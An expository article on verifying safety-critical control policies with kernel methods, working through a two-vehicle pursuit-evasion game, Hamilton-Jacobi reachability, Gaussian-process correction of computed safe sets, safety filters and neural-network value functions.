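# Kernel methods for verifying safety-critical control policies

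## What is verified, and what a kernel contributes

A control policy, or controller, is a rule that maps the current state of a machine to an action. For an aircraft, the state might be its position and heading, and the action a turn rate. Engineers now often train a neural network to serve as the policy, and nobody can tell from a network's weights what actions it will choose. Verifying a policy means showing that the machine it controls stays out of states the designer has labeled unsafe. Verification always applies to the closed loop, which is the machine together with the policy, because a policy that keeps a vehicle safe when it responds quickly can crash one that responds slowly.

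A simulation checks one trajectory at a time, and most systems have far too many trajectories to check this way (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005, *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*). Formal verification works with whole sets of states instead, but it usually needs accurate equations, and the computation required can grow steeply with the size of the system. Kernel methods are statistical techniques that predict by weighting known data points by their similarity to a new one. In verification, they mostly use samples to estimate quantities that exact computation gets wrong or cannot produce, and many of them also give a figure for how far off the estimate may be.

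*Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers* (Schön, Zhong and Soudjani, 2026) defines a safety requirement by an unsafe set and a time horizon during which the closed loop must stay out of that set.

### Two vehicles and a collision radius

The standard small example is a pursuit-evasion game. Two vehicles move in a plane at constant speed, and each chooses only how sharply to turn. The pursuer tries to come within a collision radius $r$ of the evader, and the evader tries to prevent it. Only the relative position matters, so three numbers describe the state: how far the pursuer is ahead of the evader ($x_1$), how far to its left ($x_2$), and the difference between the two headings ($\psi$). With $u$ for the evader's turn rate and $d$ for the pursuer's, the state moves according to

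$$\dot x_1 = -v_e + v_p\cos\psi + u\,x_2,\qquad \dot x_2 = v_p\sin\psi - u\,x_1,\qquad \dot\psi = d-u .$$

The terms $u\,x_2$ and $-u\,x_1$ appear because the coordinate frame turns with the evader. The policy is the rule the evader uses to pick $u$ from the state. The unsafe set is the disc of states with $g(x)\le 0$, where $g(x)=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}-r$ is the gap left before a collision.

Distance alone is a poor test of safety, because two situations that start at the same distance can have different outcomes. *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods* (Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos, 2022) sets both speeds to 0.75, turn rates up to 3 in either direction, the collision radius to 0.25 and the horizon to 1. With these values, if the pursuer starts 0.5 behind the evader on the same heading, the evader can fly straight on and the distance never drops below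 0.5, since the pursuer is no faster. If the pursuer instead starts 0.5 ahead, facing the evader, it can force a collision by flying straight. After 0.2 time units, even the hardest turn has moved the evader only about 0.04 sideways, and the distance is at most 0.21, which is inside the collision radius.

(In the version of Vertovec and colleagues the evader also wins outright once the distance reaches 1. They print $u$ and $d$ in exchanged places, which for two identical vehicles only means that the pursuer carries the coordinate frame.)

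### Can a collision be forced?

The worst-case question is whether any behaviour of the pursuer can force a collision against the best possible steering. A gust of wind or an error in the model can also take the role of $d$, and researchers call all of these the disturbance.

A yes-or-no question is awkward to compute with. The usual remedy, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain at tutorial length, is to ask for a distance instead and read the yes or no off its sign. The safety value function is

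$$V(\tau,x)=\inf_{\gamma}\,\sup_{u(\cdot)}\,\min_{0\le s\le \tau} g(x(s)),$$

the closest approach to the unsafe set within the remaining time $\tau$, when the evader steers as well as possible and the pursuer does its worst. For the pursuer 0.5 behind, $V=0.25$. For the pursuer 0.5 ahead and face to face, $V$ is about $-0.04$ or lower. The symbol $\gamma$ stands for a strategy that lets the pursuer react to the evader's steering up to the present instant but not to its future steering. Mitchell and colleagues chose this arrangement because whatever advantage it confers goes to the pursuer, so the unsafe region comes out too large if it comes out wrong at all.

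The states with $V(\tau,x)\le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set within time $\tau$. A backward reachable *set*, in the strict usage, contains only the states from which the disturbance can force a collision at exactly the final instant, so it would miss a vehicle that passed through the collision disc and left it before then.

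Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the states where $V$ is zero or less are exactly those from which a collision can be forced only under two conditions, which the literature often overlooks. The unsafe set must include its edge, and the velocities among which the disturbance chooses must form a convex set. In their counterexample, the disturbance can take only the values $-1$ and $+1$, and the controller escapes from a state where $V$ is exactly zero. They see no immediate concern for practitioners. The pursuit game meets both conditions, since the disc includes its edge and the pursuer may pick any turn rate in an interval.

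To compute $V$, one solves a Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality. In the form that Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, use, it reads

$$\max\Bigl\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau}-H(x,\nabla V),\; V-g(x)\Bigr\}=0,\qquad V(0,x)=g(x),$$

with $H(x,p)=\max_u\min_d\,p\cdot f(x,u,d)$, where $f$ is the right-hand side of the equations of motion. The part $V-g$ keeps $V$ from exceeding $g$, because the closest approach can be no larger than the present gap. Where $V=g$, the vehicles are already as close as they will get. Everywhere else the closest approach lies in the future, and $V$ changes with the remaining time at the rate $H$. For the pursuit game one can work out $H$ by hand:

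$$H = p_1(v_p\cos\psi-v_e)+p_2v_p\sin\psi+\omega\,|p_1x_2-p_2x_1-p_3|-\omega\,|p_3|,$$

where $\omega$ is the largest turn rate. Both vehicles always do best to turn as hard as they can, and the sign of the expression between the bars tells each one which way. So the solution also contains a policy, the safety controller.

A positive value of $V$ means that *some* policy avoids the collision, but the policy under test may not. To test a particular policy $\pi$ in the worst case, one replaces the maximum over $u$ with $u=\pi(x)$. The resulting tube contains the original one and may be much larger. A common alternative is a safety filter, which lets any controller act while $V$ is well above zero and switches to the safety controller when $V$ is near zero. One then needs to verify the computed $V$ instead of the controller.

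A formula for $V$ rarely exists, so classical solvers store its values at the nodes of a grid. With $m$ nodes along each of $n$ dimensions, the grid has $m^n$ nodes. Vertovec and colleagues used 21 per dimension for the pursuit game, or 9,261 nodes in total. Givens and colleagues, who still use the same game as a benchmark, took 81 per dimension for their reference solution, or about 531,000 in total. At that resolution, a system of three cars, each described by three numbers, has nine dimensions and would need roughly $1.5\times10^{17}$ nodes. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions multiplies the number of nodes by eight, and numerical stability then requires time steps about half as long.

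In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues called four or five dimensions slow but feasible. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six, and their own five-dimensional car model needed a grid of about 159 million nodes. Two decades of better hardware and software seem to have added about one dimension. A large problem also cannot always be split into small ones. *DeepReach* (2020), which replaces the grid with a neural network, identified states in a three-vehicle game that are unsafe only because all three vehicles interact, and a pairwise computation misses them.

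### How likely is a collision?

A pursuer that always makes the worst move is a poor model of sensor noise, or of another driver who is merely inattentive. The stochastic question fixes the policy and puts a probability distribution on the disturbance. Time usually runs in steps, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,w_t)$, with the noise $w_t$ drawn afresh at each step. The safety probability is the chance that the closed loop avoids the unsafe set $X_u$ throughout the horizon of $T$ steps:

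$$P_{\text{safe}}(x_0)=\Pr\bigl(x_t\notin X_u \text{ for } t=0,\dots,T\bigr).$$

The worst-case answer does not determine the safety probability. A state inside the tube can have a safety probability of 0.999 if a random pursuer hardly ever makes the sequence of turns that causes a collision. A bad policy can also bring the probability near zero for a state well outside the tube. For example, the evader with the pursuer 0.5 behind it is safe if it flies straight, but a bad policy could turn it around to meet the pursuer. Worst-case analysis becomes useless with Gaussian noise on the position, because the noise is unbounded and some sequence of it leads from any state to a collision.

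### What a guarantee ranges over

"99 per cent safe" can mean quite different things depending on what the 99 per cent is a percentage of.

The strongest claims cover *all states* in a region. An exact solution of the variational inequality would establish such a claim for the worst case.

A weaker claim covers only a fraction of states. Suppose we draw $N$ states at random from a set that a method has declared safe, simulate each, and see no collision. If a share $\epsilon$ of the set were bad, the chance of this result would be $(1-\epsilon)^N$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, 688 clean runs put that chance below one in a thousand. Sampling needs no grid, so it works in high dimension, and *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) builds on it to give probabilistic guarantees for tubes computed by a neural network. Such checks are needed because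 learned safe sets can contain unsafe states. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) reports that, in a nine-dimensional problem with three cars, the learned set contained states that ended in a collision before it was corrected. Even after a clean test, bad states could still make up as much as one per cent of the set, and they may well lie along its boundary, where a safety filter acts.

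The probability in a claim can also be taken over *the noise*, as the safety probability is. The 99 per cent is then the probability that a run is safe, so a fleet that makes a thousand runs a day could have ten collisions a day without breaking the guarantee.

Finally there is *the draw of the data*. A method that learns from recorded transitions might, by bad luck, have received an unrepresentative sample. Schön and colleagues therefore aim for a nested statement,

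$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\bigl(P_{\text{safe}}\ge p\bigr)\ge 1-\rho ,$$

in which $p$ is a probability over the noise and $1-\rho$, the confidence, is a probability over datasets. The two do not trade off against each other in operation. If the dataset was an unlucky one, the bound $p$ may simply be false for that system, on every run. Their statement also covers every state in a given initial set, so it ranges over states, noise and data at once. Anyone judging a verification should ask about each of these separately.

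### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how similar two points are. Formally it must be symmetric, and for any points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any weights $c_1,\dots,c_n$ it must satisfy $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jk(x_i,x_j)\ge0$. The squared-exponential kernel is the commonest example:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Bigr).$$

Identical points score 1, distant points score nearly 0, and the length scale $\ell$ determines what counts as distant. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the 2, so a length scale of 1 here is a bandwidth of $\sqrt2$ there.

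Each kernel generates exactly one space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. It consists of weighted sums of similarity bumps, $f=\sum_i c_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)$, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum is

$$\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,k(x_i,x_j),$$

and it measures how complex the function is by the standards of that kernel. "Reproducing" refers to the property $f(x)=\langle f,k(\cdot,x)\rangle$: the value of a function at a point is an inner product with the bump at that point. One consequence is that $|f(x)-h(x)|\le\|f-h\|\sqrt{k(x,x)}$, so two functions that are close in norm are close everywhere. Most of the guarantees that kernel methods offer go back to this inequality in one form or another.

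The kernel determines how smooth the functions in its space are. A squared-exponential kernel's space contains only infinitely differentiable functions, while Matérn kernels have an adjustable smoothness parameter and allow rougher ones. This matters for verification because safety value functions generally have kinks, as Wang and colleagues note, and no function with a kink is in the squared-exponential kernel's space.

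### A Gaussian process by hand

Gaussian process regression starts from the assumption that the unknown function is random, and that its values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution with covariances $k(x_i,x_j)$. After $n$ observations $y$ with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, and with a prior mean of zero, the prediction at a new point $x$ and its variance are

$$m(x)=k_x^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_x ,$$

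where $K$ is the matrix of similarities among the data points and $k_x$ the vector of similarities between $x$ and each of them. The matrix has one row per data point, whatever the dimension of the state. (How many data points a high-dimensional state space needs is another matter.)

Take two noise-free observations, the value 1 at $x=0$ and the value 0 at $x=1$, with $\ell=1$. The similarity of the two points is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$, so

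$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.607\\0.607&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.582&-0.960\\-0.960&1.582\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}y\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.582\\-0.960\end{pmatrix}.$$

The point $x=0.5$ has similarity $e^{-1/8}\approx0.882$ to both observations. The prediction is $0.882\times(1.582-0.960)\approx0.55$, the variance is about $1-0.970=0.030$, and the standard deviation is about 0.17. At $x=3$ the similarities are only 0.011 and 0.135. The prediction is $-0.11$ and the standard deviation is 0.99, close to the 1 the model would give with no data.

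The formula for the variance does not include the observed values $y$. If the observations were 1 and 1000, the standard deviation at 0.5 would still be 0.17 with the same kernel. The standard deviation measures how far a point is from the data, given the kernel, so a small value is not evidence that the kernel suits the function.

What does the 0.17 entitle one to claim? If the unknown function really is a draw from the Gaussian process, then it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction with probability 95 per cent, which at 0.5 means $0.55\pm0.34$. The RKHS gives another reading, without any randomness. The prediction is a weighted sum of observed values, $m(x)=\sum_iw_if(x_i)$ with $w=K^{-1}k_x$. By the reproducing property,

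$$f(x)-m(x)=\Bigl\langle f,\;k(\cdot,x)-\sum_iw_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)\Bigr\rangle ,$$

and the norm of the right-hand function in the bracket is exactly $\sigma(x)$. So if $\|f\|\le B$, then $|f(x)-m(x)|\le B\,\sigma(x)$, with certainty and at every $x$. Kanagawa and colleagues put this as an identity: the posterior standard deviation is the worst-case error over functions of norm 1. With $B=2$ the example gives $0.55\pm0.35$ at 0.5, nearly the same interval as before with an entirely different justification, and $-0.11\pm1.97$ at 3.

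The hardest assumption to justify is the value of $B$, because the data give only a lower limit for it. No function with a norm below $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}\approx1.26$ passes through both observations. Moving the second observation from $x=1$ to $x=0.1$, so that the function has to fall ten times as steeply, raises that limit to about 10. An upper limit has to come from outside knowledge of the system. The probabilistic reading can't provide one, because a random draw from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of its kernel with probability one whenever that space is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel. A user therefore has to assume either a norm bound or a Gaussian process prior, and justify that assumption.

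### What the kernel models

In a verification the unknown function can be any of several things.

Vertovec and colleagues model the error $\tilde V-V$ of a computed value function as a function of state and time. They keep the grid solution $\tilde V$ and correct it with a Gaussian process trained on sampled errors.

The stochastic question depends on the distribution of the next state given the current one. A conditional mean embedding represents that distribution in an RKHS, so the expected value of a function after one step becomes an inner product. Schön and colleagues use this representation to construct barrier certificates, which are functions that bound the probability of becoming unsafe.

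A kernel can also be used to estimate the set of reachable states. The method takes states visited in sampled runs of the closed loop and fits a function that is high near them and low elsewhere. The states where this function exceeds a chosen threshold form the estimated reachable set, which one compares with the unsafe set.

The most direct approach is to learn the dynamics $f$ and verify the policy on the learned model. Some of the earlier work that Schön and colleagues review does this with Gaussian processes, assuming that the part of the dynamics through which the control acts is known. An error in the learned model carries into later predictions, so a slightly wrong speed for the pursuer shifts the predicted position at every later step.

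## Correcting a computed safe set with a Gaussian process

A grid solution of the pursuit game is approximate, and near the boundary of the backward reachable tube a small error can make a losing state look safe. Kinks in the value function are one cause of error, because a solver estimates slopes from neighbouring nodes and there is no single slope at a kink. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that better numerical schemes still have this problem, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be.

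Vertovec and colleagues use a coarse grid. Their game ends once the distance reaches 1, so if 21 nodes per dimension cover the whole playing area, neighbouring nodes are at least 0.1 apart in position and about 18 degrees apart in heading. The collision disc is then at most five cells across. A finer grid would help, but it has the drawback described in the previous section. Vertovec and colleagues keep the coarse grid and estimate its error from simulated runs.

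### From the grid to a corrected value

The procedure starts with the grid solution $\tilde V(\tau,x)$, whose gradient $p=\nabla\tilde V$ supplies a policy for each vehicle:

$$\tilde u=\omega\,\operatorname{sign}(p_1x_2-p_2x_1-p_3),\qquad \tilde d=-\omega\,\operatorname{sign}(p_3).$$

Next, one samples states and remaining times. From each sample one runs a rollout, which is a single simulated trajectory of the closed loop, with both vehicles steering by these policies. The rollout achieves some value $J(\tau,x)$, which in the plain version of the game is the smallest gap $g$ along the trajectory. Because a simulation follows only one trajectory, it can afford much smaller steps than the grid, and $J$ is close to exact for these two policies. The recorded error is

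$$e(\tau,x)=\tilde V(\tau,x)-J(\tau,x).$$

In Vertovec and colleagues' example, the computed value at one state is 0.025, so the grid solution predicts that the evader narrowly escapes. The rollout from the same state achieves $-0.01$, which is a capture. Subtracting the error of 0.035 from the computed value changes the prediction from escape to capture.

The Gaussian process predicts the error at unsimulated states and times. It is hardly needed at a sampled state, where the simulated value is already known. After being fitted to the recorded errors, it returns a predicted error $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ at every state and time. The corrected value is $V_c=\tilde V-m$.

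One rollout corrects the computed value mainly at nearby states. Suppose the only data point is the error of 0.035, the rollout has no noise, and the kernel sets the prior standard deviation of the error to 0.05. At a nearby state A, where the error has a correlation of 0.95 with the observed one, the predicted error is $0.95\times0.035\approx0.033$ and the standard deviation is $0.05\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx0.016$. At a more distant state B, with a correlation of 0.2, the prediction is 0.007 and the standard deviation is 0.049. Further out, the predicted error goes to zero and the corrected value returns to the uncorrected grid value, so only the standard deviation still indicates that no rollout started nearby.

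The last change is to recompute both policies from the corrected gradient, $\nabla V_c=\nabla\tilde V-\nabla m$. This is more prone to error than correcting the value, because rollouts supply values but no slopes, and the slope of $m$ has to be inferred from those values using the kernel's smoothness assumptions. Where the expression that decides a vehicle's turning direction is near zero, a small error in slope can reverse the turn.

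The correction is also circular, because the recorded errors come from the old policies. Once the policies change, $V_c$ predicts the outcomes of runs that no longer happen. Comparing $V_c$ with new rollouts under the new policies shows whether this matters. If the disagreement is still large, one can refit, but repeated refitting is not guaranteed to converge.

### How much error the correction removed

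Vertovec and colleagues collected 1,000 samples and compared several regression methods by five-fold cross-validation. They split the samples into five equal parts and predicted each part with models fitted to the other four. The Gaussian processes had an error of about 0.027, compared with 0.032 for the best tree-based method and at least 0.042 for the linear models.

The Gaussian process's lead over the trees is small compared with the remaining error. But an ordinary decision tree predicts the same number throughout each region of its partition, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and subtracting its prediction would leave the policies unchanged except at the region boundaries. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel provides a slope that can change the policies.

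After the correction, the error in the value fell from 0.048 to 0.016, or from about a fifth of the collision radius to about a fifteenth. This is a large improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the cross-validation error of 0.027. Subtracting predictions that are off by 0.027, without changing the policies, should leave an error of about 0.027 at new states. The 0.016 therefore cannot measure the same thing. The difference could come from the recomputed policies, the choice of test states, or the type of average used. For a state that nobody has simulated, 0.027 seems the safer error to assume.

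Both figures are summaries over many states and neither is a bound, but verification depends on the few states where the error is large and the computed value is barely positive. A thousand samples are also few for a problem with four dimensions, three for the state and one for the remaining time, because they correspond to between five and six points per dimension. A Gaussian process fitted to that many points can learn errors that vary slowly across the game, but it can easily miss a narrow ridge of error along a kink.

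Errors may also come from the model itself, not just the grid. Vertovec and colleagues tested this by changing the vehicles' speeds and retraining the Gaussian process. A changed speed can cause a much larger error than a coarse grid. In the earlier example, the pursuer starts 0.5 behind the evader and the value at equal speeds is 0.25. If the pursuer's speed is 1.0 instead of 0.75 and the evader flees in a straight line, the pursuer is exactly at the collision radius when the horizon ends. The computed value is then off by about 0.25, roughly five times the average error before correction.

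Retraining can correct such an error only if the new rollouts come from the real system or from a simulator with the right speeds. The old Gaussian process's standard deviation does not reveal the error, because it does not depend on the observed values. It stays small near the old samples even though every prediction there may now be wrong.

### The opponent in the rollout

A rollout pits the evader against one particular pursuer, the one that steers by the same computed value function. A verifier wants to know how the evader's policy $\tilde u$ fares against the best possible pursuer. Write $V^{\tilde u}$ for the closest approach in that case. The computed pursuer is one of the candidates, and $\tilde u$ is one of the policies the evader could have used, so

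$$V^{\tilde u}(\tau,x)\le J(\tau,x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\tilde u}(\tau,x)\le V(\tau,x).$$

$J$ may be above or below the true value $V$. It is too low if the evader made the worse mistakes and too high if the pursuer did.

By the first inequality, a collision in a rollout proves that the policy $\tilde u$ loses from that state, as long as the simulation is accurate. The state may still lie outside the true backward reachable tube, because a better evader might have escaped, but it is unsafe for a system that runs $\tilde u$. A rollout without a collision is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that $\tilde u$ survives the pursuer used in that rollout.

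The correction has the same asymmetry. Where the recorded error is positive, the grid value is higher than $\tilde u$ can achieve, so lowering it is justified. But suppose the computed value is $-0.01$ and the rollout achieves 0.02 because the pursuer turned the wrong way. The recorded error is $-0.03$, and subtracting it raises the value to 0.02. This moves the state into the safe set, although a better pursuer would still win. A cautious user could set negative errors to zero before fitting, so that the pursuer's mistakes never enlarge the safe set. However, this would also leave the value too low wherever the grid solution underestimates it.

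*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference a better pursuer can make. It reports games between evaders and pursuers from several methods, in a setting closely related to this one. Each vehicle moves at 0.5 metres per second and turns at up to 1.9 radians per second, and the capture radius is 0.36 metres. The games began from 100 states that are narrowly safe according to a reference grid solution, with values between 0 and 0.1. DeepReach is the neural network method from the previous section. The MADR method trains such a network with additional data from simulated games, and ISAACS trains a controller and an adversary together by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of the 100 starts from which each evader lost.

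| Source of the evader's policy | Losses to the pursuer from the same method | Losses to the grid pursuer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grid solution | 10 | 10 |
| MADR | 17 | 17 |
| DeepReach | 45 | 71 |
| ISAACS | 32 | 60 |

Rollouts against the DeepReach pursuer would have shown the DeepReach evader losing from 45 starts. The grid pursuer beat it from 71, so there are at least 26 starts from which the evader escapes the DeepReach pursuer but loses to the grid pursuer. The grid evader also did better against the DeepReach pursuer, which never caught it, than against the grid pursuer, which caught it from ten starts.

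For MADR the two columns agree. That is encouraging, but it also exposes the weakness of self-play as a test. An evader and a pursuer that share a value function tend to share its mistakes, and the pursuer's mistake can hide the evader's. Self-play is therefore most reliable when the value function is already accurate, which is what the test is supposed to find out. (The grid solution's ten losses are themselves errors of the kind that Vertovec and colleagues correct. With an exact solution the evader would have escaped from all 100 starts.)

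The training procedure of Teoh and colleagues contains a partial remedy. One part of it holds the evader's policy fixed and searches for a better pursuer:

1. Sample 100 random sequences of pursuer actions around a central one.
2. Simulate each against the fixed evader and keep the sequence with the smallest gap.
3. Use that sequence as the new centre and repeat, ten rounds in all.

A verifier could record the smallest gap found this way instead of $J$. If the candidates include the computed pursuer's own run, this gap is at most $J$, and further search can only lower it. For 1,000 sampled states, this takes a million short simulations, which is feasible for a system with three state variables. The search still gives only an upper bound on $V^{\tilde u}$, since it may miss a better sequence. In three dimensions, one can also substitute $\tilde u$ into the variational inequality and solve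 for the best pursuer on a finer grid, though the result still has that grid's numerical error.

### What the 95 per cent band covers

The band $m\pm1.96\,\sigma$ around the predicted error is a true 95 per cent band only if the errors follow the Gaussian process, and Vertovec and colleagues acknowledge that the error need not be Gaussian. The band is likely to be inaccurate in this game, because two neighbouring starts can lead the evader to turn in opposite directions and end with quite different gaps, and a smooth kernel blurs such a jump.

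The band is therefore empirical, and its coverage can be checked by counting the held-out errors that fall outside it. Of 1,000 such errors, about 50 should fall outside, about 25 of them on the dangerous side, where the grid overestimates safety by more than the band allows. Even if the total is correct, most of the misses may lie near the boundary of the tube, where a safety filter depends on the band. So it makes sense to count misses separately for states whose computed value is close to zero.

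The band also applies to one state at a time. A claim about a whole safe set has to hold at all of its states together, and for that the band must be much wider. Figures for a related problem come from Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*. They apply the Gaussian process to the dynamics and leave the value function to the solver. From observed velocities it predicts a velocity $\mu(x,u)$ with covariance $\Sigma(x,u)$ for every state and control. The solver then uses a pessimistic version of the rate $H$,

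$$\hat H^{\beta}(x,p)=\max_u\Bigl\{p^\top\mu(x,u)-\beta\sqrt{p^\top\Sigma(x,u)\,p}\Bigr\}.$$

The factor $\beta$ corresponds to the 1.96. If the true velocity lies within $\beta$ standard deviations of the prediction for every state and control, then $\hat H^\beta$ never exceeds the true $H$. The computed value therefore never exceeds the true value, so the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

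Oh and colleagues tested this on a system with two state variables, drawing its dynamics from the Gaussian process itself so that the assumptions held exactly. For a probability of 90 per cent, sampling gave $\beta=4.73$ at the points the solver uses, and an analytic bound gave $\beta=6.45$ for the whole continuous domain. The resulting sets contained 74.6 and 63.0 per cent of the truly safe states, respectively. These values of $\beta$ do not carry over to the pursuit game, which has a different unknown function, but they show roughly how much larger than 1.96 the factor may need to be to cover all states at once.

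The guarantee that Oh and colleagues prove is much stronger than an empirical band, but it assumes a correct Gaussian process prior, noise-free velocity data and a system without an opponent. It also doesn't cover the error in the grid solution that this section began with. Their theorem for the continuous domain assumes an exact solution of the variational inequality. Their theorem for the grid compares a grid solution under the learned dynamics with one under the true dynamics, and both can be wrong in the same way near a kink. To cover grid error as well as error in the learned dynamics, a user would also need to correct the grid solution.

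Rollouts can also support a guarantee without any Gaussian assumption. The method in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* finds the highest computed value among the states whose rollouts failed, raises the boundary of the safe set from zero to that value, and repeats with fresh samples until no rollout fails. If the final round had 1,000 rollouts and none failed, we could say with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 1.6 per cent of the remaining set is unsafe.

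The sampling method has the drawback of applying the same margin everywhere. In the example with the computed value of 0.025, the boundary would rise to at least 0.025 even in regions where the grid is accurate, whereas a Gaussian process lowers the value mainly around the bad state. The two methods are easy to combine, because the sampling method accepts any value function together with its policy. One can first correct the grid solution with the Gaussian process, then use rollouts that were left out of the fit to find the margin the corrected function still needs. That margin should be smaller if the correction has removed the worst errors.

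However, the proof relies on the systems in that work having no disturbance. When there is no opponent, a rollout that stays out of the unsafe set shows that some control avoids it. If the game included a pursuer, the 1.6 per cent figure would apply only to the pursuer used in the rollouts.

### When the safety filter should take over

Vertovec and colleagues also want to use the standard deviation while the vehicle is moving. Their hybrid controller is a safety filter around an unrestricted controller that pursues the vehicle's task. They add large uncertainty about the error as a reason to hand over to the safety controller.

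A rule that follows this reasoning lets the unrestricted controller act only while

$$\tilde V(\tau,x)-m(\tau,x)-1.96\,\sigma(\tau,x)>0 .$$

If the computed value is 0.08 at both states A and B from the earlier calculation, the corrected value is 0.047 at A and 0.073 at B. Subtracting 1.96 standard deviations leaves about 0.016 at A, so the unrestricted controller may continue. At B it leaves $-0.023$, so the safety controller takes over. B looks safer than A on the corrected value alone, but only because no rollout near B has yet revealed an error.

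The formula in the preprint reverses the switching rule, so it lets the unrestricted controller act when the standard deviation is large. This contradicts the reasoning in the text and is presumably a mistake, but a filter that implements the formula literally does not intervene where nobody has checked the value function. In the example, it would leave the vehicle unprotected at B.

The paper's terminology can mislead in a similar way. The abstract names the marginal likelihood of the Gaussian process as the measure of confidence that triggers the switch. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that the model assigns to all the observed data together:

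$$\log p(y)=-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma_n^2I)-\tfrac n2\log 2\pi .$$

Vertovec and colleagues use the predictive standard deviation, not the log marginal likelihood, to decide at which states to switch. The log marginal likelihood is one number for the whole dataset, which people mostly use to choose a kernel's length scale, so it can't distinguish one state from another. In the two-point example in the previous section, it is about $-2.40$, while the standard deviation is 0.17 at $x=0.5$ and 0.99 at $x=3$.

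Even with the inequality the right way round, handing over may not help. The safety controller steers by the gradient of the same corrected value function, and where the error in the value is uncertain, the gradient is usually uncertain too. At B the vehicle would hand control to a policy that nobody has tested there. Handing over helps more if it happens earlier, while the vehicle is still among well-sampled states and the safety controller can keep it there. This suggests setting the threshold somewhat above zero and running more rollouts from the states that the unrestricted controller tends to visit. If the threshold is too high, however, the filter interrupts the task when there is no danger.

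Vertovec and colleagues did not test the hybrid controller, so it is unknown how often it would switch or whether it would prevent captures. Later the same year, they simulated a hybrid controller for an aircraft that generates electricity by pulling on a tether while flying figures of eight (Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos, 2022, *Safety-Aware Hybrid Control of Airborne Wind Energy Systems*). They computed its safety controller from a simplified model with few state variables and tested it on a more detailed model. The safety controller takes over when the aircraft approaches the boundary of the states from which it can still manoeuvre safely, so the switch depends on the value function and not on the uncertainty of its error. With the ordinary controller alone, the force exceeded the limit of 1.87 kilonewtons and the tether broke before the aircraft had finished one cycle.

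## Learning a safe set with a neural network and bounding its error

The Gaussian process correction needs a grid solution, but a three-car system with nine state variables is already too large for a grid. DeepReach avoids the grid by representing the safety value function as a neural network $V_\theta(\tau,x)$ with weights $\theta$. The network is trained to roughly satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality at randomly chosen states and times. This training gives no bound on the error. Researchers have tried to bound it by sampling and by formal proof, and more recently they have changed the training so that most errors fall on the safe side.

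### Training without a grid

Each training step draws a fresh batch of random states and remaining times, about 65,000 of them in the experiments of Givens and colleagues. At each point, automatic differentiation gives the exact slopes of the network, and from these one computes the residual

$$r_\theta=\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial\tau}-H(x,\nabla V_\theta).$$

For the true value function, the larger of $r$ and $V-g$ is zero everywhere. The loss is the average amount by which the network misses this:

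$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\max\{r_\theta,\;V_\theta-g\}\bigr| .$$

Training therefore needs no examples of correct values, only the equations of motion and the function $g$.

The neurons apply a sine to their input. Most networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its slope jumps from one piece to the next, which is awkward when the loss depends on slopes. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so the slopes of a sinusoidal network vary smoothly. Givens and colleagues used three layers of 512 neurons.

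The variational inequality has many solutions if one ignores the condition $V(0,x)=g(x)$. In the pursuit game, the constant $V=-0.25$ satisfies it exactly, because all derivatives are zero and $g$ is never below $-0.25$. This solution makes every state unsafe. The original DeepReach added a second loss term for the mismatch with $g$ at $\tau=0$, and the user had to choose its weight. Later versions build the condition into the network's output:

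$$V_\theta(\tau,x)=g(x)+\tau\,N_\theta(\tau,x),$$

where $N_\theta$ is the raw network. At $\tau=0$ the second term vanishes, whatever the weights are. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, use $e^{-\tau}g+(1-e^{-\tau})N_\theta$ instead, so that the kinks of $g$ have less influence at longer times.

The network can still drift to a wrong solution after an exact start, so DeepReach also uses a curriculum. Training begins at $\tau=0$ and slowly extends to longer remaining times. The value at $\tau=0.5$ depends on the values at shorter times, which the network has roughly learned by the time training reaches 0.5. For the three cars, the range grew over 50,000 of the 60,000 training epochs.

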